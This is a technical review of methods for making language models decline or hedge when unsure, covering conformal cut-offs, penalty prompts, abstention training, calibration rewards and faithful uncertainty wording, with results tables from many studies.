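Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied whole answers to school science questions. When they moderately changed the mix of easy and hard questions after calibration, a single cut-off exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. In tests without such a change, adding cut-offs for each level of difficulty eliminated violations in 500 trials for two of the three models. But the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to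 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Only about 2% of the answers given were wrong, so the method withheld far more answers than the 10% limit required.

Separate cut-offs also need enough examples in each group. Even if every answer above the cut-off is right, certifying an error limit of 10% using the Clopper–Pearson bound with δ = 5% takes 29 such answers, a limit of 5% takes 59, and a limit of 1% takes 299. Collecting 299 checked answers is easy for famous battles but may be impossible for the minor officials of one province.

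Moving to a new set of questions does more damage than changing the mix. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used TriviaQA to convert P(True) into a probability of being right, then applied a 75% cut-off to PopQA, with questions drawn evenly from ten levels of popularity. The models answered 29% of the questions, and so many answers were wrong that declining every question would have scored better. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the cut-off too cautious. Calibrating on obscure questions is therefore the safer mistake, though it makes the model decline questions it would have answered correctly.

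Kotte found that the 10% limit failed in 14 of 16 transfers between question sets or text-labelling tasks. Adjusting the cut-off after each graded answer didn't help, whatever the size of the adjustment. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that some ways of scoring claims held up better under such changes in data with one model but did worse with another, so a developer can't rely on a particular kind of score to solve the problem.

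### The cost in right answers

A strict limit can require a lot of declining even with a perfect score. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the developer allows a share α of wrong answers among those given, Kotte shows that the model must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. For a model that is wrong 25% of the time and a limit of 5%, this is 21%. It would decline 211 of 1,000 questions, all of which it would have got wrong. Five models that Kotte tested were wrong on an average of 80% of web-search questions from Natural Questions, so a 10% limit required declining at least 78% of them.

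Real scores rank answers imperfectly, so a model must also withhold some right answers to reach the same limit. Yona and colleagues focused on this problem in a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They argue that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, not by getting better at telling which facts they know. They call the lack of this ability the discrimination gap and suspect it is inherently hard to close.

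Published AUROCs include an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies.

The simulation in the first section, in which an AUROC of 0.71 meant losing 52% of right answers, counts errors as a share of all questions, which is more lenient than counting them as a share of the answers given. The table below shows calculated rather than experimental results. It assumes 750 right and 250 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80, and scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong.

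| Limit on errors among answers given | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| 15% | 645 | 114 | 105 |
| 10% | 498 | 55 | 252 |
| 5% | 250 | 13 | 500 |
| 2% | 64 | 1 | 686 |

Reducing errors to 5% of the answers given leaves about 250 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the right answers are lost. Yona and colleagues' measure instead allows at most 50 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, and the loss would be about 270 right answers. Under the table's 5% limit, a better score reduces the loss to about 200 right answers at an AUROC of 0.90 and 80 at 0.95.

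The evidence that the gap is inherent is weaker than the evidence that it makes models give up correct answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues point out that probes often fail on new subjects, that models make some errors with high confidence, and that training a model to confess its misbehaviour did not teach it to confess fabrications. They also plot leading models' results on a version of SimpleQA. Most models answer nearly everything and make many errors, the cautious ones give fewer right answers, and none combines many right answers with few errors. But different models know different amounts, so the plot can't show how much of a cautious model's low score comes from declining.

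They also write that no reported method comes near an AUROC of 0.95 on knowledge-intensive tasks. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained reached 0.95 to 0.98 on TriviaQA, so the gap can be small for ordinary trivia. For the rare facts that Yona and colleagues have in mind, the evidence is still on their side. (Their own proposal, having the model answer and express its doubt, belongs to a later section.)

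### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A developer could avoid scores and calibration sets by telling the model the penalty for an error and letting it decide whether to answer. This doesn't require access to probabilities, and the penalty can change from one question to the next. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough.

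In Moon's November 2026 study, smaller open models hardly responded to the size of the penalty. Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training, on 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, which ranged from 50% to 99%. In some tests Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

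The table gives the percentage of questions declined, on half of the question set. The single-model rows are for released versions.

| Model | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 75% | Rule only, 90% | With added line, 50% | With added line, 75% | With added line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
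| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Average of all 12 versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the average from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the average by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also had a larger effect than the threshold. Models declined 55% of questions when told they could abstain, with no threshold given, and 9% when asked for a short reply.

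A model that declines at a steady rate may still be following the rule. If its confidence in nearly all its answers was below 50%, it should decline them at every threshold. This could explain most of the results with the added line. It can't explain why a model declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, unless the threshold itself changed the model's confidence. Without the line, models made such inconsistent decisions on between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the version.

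Moon also tested whether the models could apply the rule when told the probability that their answer was correct. The prompt showed a model its own answer and this probability, then asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3 14B did much better, at 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, its rate of declining was only 3.4 points higher at the highest threshold in the table than at the lowest.

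With the rule alone and a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than if they had declined every question, but OLMo 2 32B scored better than it would have by declining them all. The study covers short factual questions and models far smaller than the leading ones. Models can also be too cautious when told a low threshold. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%.

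An external cut-off at least responds to the threshold, because raising the threshold can never release more answers. Moon had the 12 versions answer every question, then withheld each answer whose P(True), rescaled using labelled questions of the same kind, was below the threshold. On average this released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The models with the added line answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. The external cut-off scored clearly higher at 50%, where it released many more right answers. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% both methods scored about the same as declining everything. A developer can also change an external cut-off at any time, whereas a model trained to decline has one built-in answer rate, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

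### Setting the cut-off from the cost of an error

A limit such as 5% may not reflect how much harm errors do. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), the threshold derived earlier. The next table applies this rule to the same 1,000 imaginary answers, assuming the scores have been converted into accurate probabilities. The value is the number of right answers minus L times the number of wrong ones.

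| Cost of an error (L) | Cut-off | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Value | Value under the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 702 | 157 | 545 | 237 |
| 3 | 75% | 543 | 69 | 336 | 211 |
| 9 | 90% | 279 | 16 | 134 | 132 |
| 19 | 95% | 127 | 4 | 51 | 0 |

The 5% limit is close to ideal when an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. For casual trivia, it loses more than half of the possible value, and if an error does 19 times as much harm, it is worth no more than declining every question. A 75% cut-off applies to the least certain answer the system gives, so the error rate across all the answers given is only 11%, not 25%.

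Accurate probabilities are convenient but not essential. A developer can try each cut-off on held-out questions and keep the one with the highest total value. This requires only a score that ranks answers well and an estimate of L, which will usually be rough. A tutor's error about a minor official might do as much harm as two right answers do good, and an error about a drug dose might do a thousand times as much. In the second case, it may be best for the model not to answer from memory at all.

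The best way to check the cut-off is to grade the answers closest to it. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and declining scores zero, answers just above the cut-off should be right about 75% of the time. The cut-off is too low if only 55% of them are right, and too high if 90% of those just below it are right. The system has to store the answers it withholds from users so that they can be graded too.

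Kotte gives another reason to grade withheld answers. If the questions can change in any way, a method that learns only from the answers it gives cannot guarantee an error limit unless it stops answering. A monitor that also received the correct results for declined questions never exceeded the limit in the 16 transfers, because it declined whenever it could not certify an answer as safe.

Developers should run these checks separately on obscure subjects, because a good average can hide a cut-off that works badly for them. If the value is below zero for any group of questions, declining the whole group would be better. Developers can also track the share of questions answered, which requires no grading. If a system calibrated to answer 40% of questions begins to answer 25% or 60%, the questions have probably changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that all is well, since answers about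 invented battles can score as high as answers about real ones.

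## Training a model to decline

Post-training can make "I don't know" one of a model's ordinary answers, whereas a cut-off is applied only after the model has written an answer. But most post-training has other aims, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems, and it can make a model's confidence less reliable as a side effect.

### How post-training changes confidence

GPT-4 was an early and well-known example of a model whose calibration got worse with training after the base model stage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report for the finding that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training hurts their calibration even when accuracy improves. This training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people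 prefer. Assistants are also more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

Moon compared four families of open models after supervised tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, and after preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about 9 percentage points higher on average after preference tuning, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon applied temperature scaling at both stages, the calibration errors differed by at most 0.015 and the AUROCs by at most 0.016. Preference tuning had mostly inflated the confidence scores without reordering them, and a developer can correct this inflation with a single parameter.

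Training a model to reason can disturb the order too. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The supervised version learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The reinforcement-learning version generated its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own solutions and a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

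They then measured confidence before, during and after the reasoning by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few tokens. The AUROC below is the chance that a problem the model could solve had higher confidence at the start than one it couldn't. The last two columns show the percentage of problems solved by a vote among many solutions, and by a vote among only the most confident 10%.

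| Version | AUROC before reasoning | All solutions vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.59 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the model's early confidence tended to be higher on problems it would fail, but its confidence over the finished solution became useful. The distilled version had the best early confidence of the four versions, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. The supervised version's confidence was most useful during the reasoning, for stopping unpromising solutions early.

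These results come from one small model and only from mathematics. The early measure depends only on the first token, so it may partly reflect how standard an opening phrase is. Still, the results suggest that a cut-off fitted before a round of training may not work after it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found the same problem with ordinary supervised tuning, where a score's ranking quality could drop sharply from one pass through the training data to the next.

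Distillation can also harm calibration. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that the standard method leaves models overconfident in the percentages they state. It proposes having the model attempt each training question several times and using its measured success rate as the target for its stated confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B. Tuning on the solutions supplied with a set of arithmetic problems, however, cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

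### Teaching facts the model does not have

Supervised tuning also risks training a model to give specific answers it has no basis for, because the people or programs that write the examples may include facts the model never learned in pretraining.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know leads to more false answers. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation. They asked each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and labelled the fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts.

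The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and answered fewer test questions correctly. The worst case was a training set of only unknown facts, where accuracy on test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

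Tuning on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on question types not in the tuning set. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general habit of answering without a basis. Long training alone can't explain the drop, since accuracy barely fell over 50 passes when they removed the unknown facts. But new facts might also have overwritten old ones, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

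A developer can avoid most of the harm by stopping early or by leaving out the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the questions and replacing the answers with "I don't know". The table shows what this did when half of the training facts were unknown, with figures per 100 test questions calculated from their results:

| Answers to unknown facts in training | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
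|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, raising the net score from −14 to +14. This is a large improvement for such a simple change, although the test questions were of the same types as the training questions.

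### Sorting questions by what the model can answer

The idea of relabelling is slightly older. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, sort the training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares its answers with the reference answers.
3. The program adds "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right, and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
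4. The developer tunes the model on these examples.

After tuning, the model answers a question, and a program then prompts it to indicate whether it is sure. A developer can withhold the answer if the model indicates that it is unsure. A variant of the method replaces the reference answer with an expression of uncertainty. Developers have to repeat the sorting for each new model because different models have learned different facts.

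One attempt per question is a crude test of knowledge. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing guesses right a quarter of the time, and the tuning then teaches it to be sure of those guesses. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This method needs no reference answers and usually worked about as well or better, but it labels a false answer as sure if the model repeats it every time.

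The R-Tuning paper reports average precision, which is the share of answers that are right, averaged over confidence cut-offs from strict to lenient. On multiple-choice exams, LLaMA-13B scored 69% with R-Tuning and 52% with ordinary tuning on subjects from the training set, and 77% and 67% on new subjects. The gains were less consistent on short factual questions about new subjects, where R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64% to 77% but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78% to 75%. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so not all of these gains come from better ranking of answers by confidence.

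Zhang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-13B on questions with false premises. The model declined 96% of them after R-Tuning and 6% after ordinary tuning, even though the prompt used after ordinary tuning allowed it to decline. But the model should have declined every question in that test, so one that declined everything would have scored 100%.

The main version of R-Tuning still trains the model on the right answers to unfamiliar questions, which is the kind of training Gekhman and colleagues warn about. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, which probably limited the harm.

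### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Declining therefore never scores better than guessing, as on most benchmarks. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models are worse at declining. Its 20 sets of questions include over 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Others have false premises, no known answer, or answers that changed after the model's training.

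The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the assistants they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on, and often invented information missing from the questions. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but it declined no more often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another.

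The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't. The experiments on invented history found a similar gap.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Supervised and preference tuning made it decline more often on most kinds of questions, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, made it decline less often. On questions with missing context, however, declining dropped sharply during supervised tuning, possibly because the training examples included few such questions. A prompt that described when to decline helped both reasoning models and ordinary assistants, without causing much unnecessary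 declining.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model judged whether each response declined, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. Most of the questions have no answer or leave out information needed to answer them, so a model could do badly on them and still decline when it hasn't learned a fact. Reasoning training does not inevitably make models guess. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini reasons before answering but declined about half of SimpleQA's questions.

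### Rewards for declining

A developer can change the reward so that guessing no longer pays. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a reward that depends on a threshold τ stated in the prompt:

- 1 − τ for a right answer
- −τ for a wrong answer
- 0 for declining

At a threshold τ of 85%, a right answer gains 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. This is the rule from the section on guessing on a different scale, and answering still has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above τ.

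The reward can fail to teach a model to decline if the model never declines during training. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to each question, and a response becomes more likely if its reward is above the average of the others. If one response is right and three are wrong, the right one earns 1 − τ and each wrong one earns −τ. The difference is exactly 1, whether τ is 60% or 90%. The penalty cancels out unless at least one response declines, so a model that always guesses has no example of declining to learn from.

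In an early phase of the study, Terven and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with this reward and one with ordinary accuracy as the reward. They scored both on TriviaQA with penalties for errors. The copy trained with this reward averaged 0.034 points per question, and the copy trained on accuracy averaged −0.133. Declining every question would have scored 0. This result partly fills a gap in the argument by Kalai and colleagues, who did not measure how the choice of reward affects guessing. However, the comparison covers only one short training recipe, and the test used the same scoring rule as the first reward.

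Terven and colleagues' main comparison, from October 2026, was between training the model to decline and training a separate selector to choose which of its answers to release. The selector was the P(True) scorer they had trained on 8,000 labelled answers. They tested both approaches on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which they had used in the reinforcement learning. The scores below are average rewards per question, and the other figures are percentages.

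| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among these | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among these | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.141 | 57.1 | 74.1 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46.3 | 31.0 | −0.027 | 23.4 | 58.5 | −0.077 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty set by threshold | 27.6 | 22.1 | 0.009 | 10.0 | 48.5 | −0.023 |
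| Original P(True), rescaled | 20.2 | 23.0 | 0.024 | 10.7 | 63.6 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 0.042 | 9.5 | 43.0 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the original P(True) filter, and fewer of them were wrong. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the original filter released two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 21%. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the original filter, which is good evidence that the selector is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

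The results for reinforcement learning are inconclusive. Terven and colleagues tried four versions, each with three random starting points, and which versions did better depended on the starting point. Each run used only 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000. A longer or differently designed run might do better. But the selector also needed much less training time. Its three runs took under two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24.

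No method had a positive score on NQ-Open. The selector ranked answers there better than the original filter did, but Terven and colleagues had rescaled its scores on TriviaQA, and the automatic grader marked 43% of the answers the selector released as wrong. Some of these were probably correct. Even after the researchers corrected the grades they had reviewed, the selector's score stayed slightly below zero.

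### Rewards for honest confidence

Training can also reward the model for an accurate estimate of its own chances, and leave the decision to decline to a cut-off. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer, and then state its confidence q as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose that the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right:

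| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

Raising the stated confidence from 30% to 60% gains 0.33 if the answer is right and costs 0.27 if it is wrong. But the answer is wrong 70% of the time, so overstating confidence loses on average. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

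p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model always does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

The first term in the reward is necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly stated a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average, but it could lose nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward avoids this problem, as do similar rewards with a bounded penalty. A logarithmic penalty is unbounded and does not avoid the problem. With natural logarithms, an honest 30% would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would again score higher, with a reward of 0.

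Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each came with eight paragraphs of text, but the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They compared the result with the same model trained only for accuracy:

| | Accuracy reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
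| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other question sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets: ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other question sets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward made stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the reward's effect, because the other model had no training in stating confidence. But prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

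The improvement in discrimination is less impressive. An AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69 is slightly below the usual published range for factual questions, so a strict cut-off would still withhold many right answers. On HotpotQA, using word probabilities from the model trained only for accuracy to rank its answers worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat its most probable answer, which hides the alternatives. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the new training raised the average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three from 0.65 to 0.77. But the first of the three was right only 43% of the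 time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give a single answer.

### When a model learns the wrong rule

A model trained on examples of declining might learn to decline whenever a question looks hard or the prompt has a certain form, rather than when it lacks the fact. Either rule could fit the training examples well. Moon found signs of both rules after tuning OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions. In the training examples, the model answered only when its own rescaled P(True) was above the threshold in the prompt, which was either 50% or 90%.

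At a threshold of 75%, the tuned model answered only about 1% of new questions. It declined 94–95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated probability above 75%. To detect this problem, a developer has to make the original model answer every question and count how many of its right answers the tuned model withholds, because a low error rate would not reveal it.

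Declining also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to over 93%. The extra sentence gave the model no new knowledge, so what it had learned about declining was tied to the form of the prompt. A developer can check for this by adding harmless instructions and seeing whether the model still declines the same questions.

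Moon then tested whether the model had learned anything about its own knowledge. Moon compared it with a rule based on how often other models answered each question correctly, and with a version of OLMo tuned on a different model's labels. It chose which questions to answer no better than either, so it had apparently learned which questions are hard for language models in general. Such a model would decline a question about an obscure fact it knew and answer an easy-looking question whose answer it didn't know.

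These failures do not always occur. When Moon tuned a second version of OLMo at four thresholds instead of two, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. However, the extra sentence still made it answer 93% of them. In a single run, Qwen2.5-7B learned more from its own labels than from another model's. Moon also cites work in which models trained for one fixed penalty did better than an external cut-off when the penalty was high.

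A model trained to decline can do so too often or too rarely on new subjects. The tuned OLMo model declined all 300 questions in a version of SimpleQA at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which avoided wrong answers but made it useless for those questions. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained released too many wrong answers on NQ-Open. Calibration can also improve while accuracy falls. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a brief supervised stage before reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

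To detect these failures, a developer needs test questions on subjects absent from the training set, and should compare the model's score with the score for declining every question. The test should also include questions about invented events. Every question in the studies by Terven, Damani and their colleagues has a real answer, so their results don't show whether a model trained with these rewards would decline to describe a battle that never took place.

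## Having the model state and explain its uncertainty

A model that is unsure of an answer can still give it and express doubt, either with a percentage, as with the calibration reward in the previous section, or with a hedge such as "I think". This helps only if the stated doubt matches how unsure the model is. It helps more if the model can also give the right reason for its doubt.

### Learning to state a confidence

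In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers, which they believe nobody had done before. They trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on arithmetic questions. GPT-3's difficulties with arithmetic differ from people's, so it could not succeed by copying human expressions of doubt.

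They first gave GPT-3 100 problems of each type and measured the share it got right. They then fine-tuned it to follow each answer with that share. If GPT-3 solved 30% of the problems of one type, every answer of that type got the label 30%, including the right ones. The training set had about 10,000 additions and subtractions, and the test used other kinds of problem. The table gives the Brier score, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

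| Source of confidence | Problems with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Trained true-or-false check | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated percentages did best on problems such as "Name any prime number below 208", although they were too low. They were no better than a constant percentage on multiplication and division. The training labels also describe types of problem, so GPT-3 never had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a type during training.

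### Words that match internal doubt

Calibration compares confidence with the truth. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared a model's wording with its own internal confidence instead. Uncertainty is faithful, in their sense, when the two match. They measured this in three steps:

1. A second model rates how decisive the answer's wording is, as the probability a reader would give the claim after seeing only that wording.
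2. The first model answers the same question 20 more times. Its internal confidence is the share of these answers that do not contradict the claim.
3. A program calculates the gap between the two numbers, averaged over the n claims in the answer.

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a model gives 1642 as a minor official's year of birth, and half of its 20 further answers contradict this. "She was born in 1642" has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, so its faithfulness is 0.5. "She may have been born in 1642" has a faithfulness of 1 if readers take it to mean 50%. The true year doesn't affect either score.

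Some models are unsure more often than others, so the overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. Five models from Google and OpenAI scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they never hedged. Asking for hedges raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, but the hedges were still only weakly related to the models' confidence.

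A model can also get a fairly high score without tracking its own confidence. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it hedges every claim at 50%, the average gap between the two is 0.25. The score is then 0.75, even though the user can't tell from the hedges which answers to doubt.

### Better prompts and better training

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with no instruction to hedge. They rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the researchers chose the best of several simple prompts for each model and question set.

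Their own method, MetaFaith, adds a system prompt that describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. They also tried the examples without the description. These are the scores on PopQA, with ranges where prompts written by two different models gave different results:

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges | Examples and description |
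|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 61%, and people preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. But examples of hedges account for half or more of each gain in the table, and no score in the table exceeds the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer equally. Much of the improvement could therefore come from hedging more often rather than from hedging the answers most likely to be wrong.

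Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained the model instead. It writes several responses to a question, with a confidence score after each sentence. A program checks what share of these scores are close to the model's internal confidence, again measured by consistency. The model also predicts this share. If a response is more faithful than average, the training signal for its faithfulness is multiplied by

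1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

If 80% of the scores match, the multiplier is 1.99 when the model predicts 70% and 1.36 when it predicts 0%. The model therefore learns most from faithful responses when it predicted their faithfulness accurately. Another model can then turn the scores into hedges suited to the reader.

The training used 2,000 questions from PopQA. These are averages over ten sets of questions:

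| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The two small trained models did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which are much larger and scored 0.70 and 0.61 with the MetaFaith prompt. Uniform hedging probably doesn't explain this, since the trained models' stated confidence followed their internal confidence at every level on PopQA.

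The gain over the original models is less certain because they may have been scored differently. The researchers used a revised version of the faithfulness score, but the original Llama's results on all ten question sets match, to two decimals, those in the MetaFaith paper, which used the older version. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning should be more reliable.

With the feedback, Llama's words matched its internal confidence better, but that confidence predicted less accurately whether its answers were right. The Brier score between internal confidence and correctness was 0.26, compared with 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

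### Hedging instead of declining

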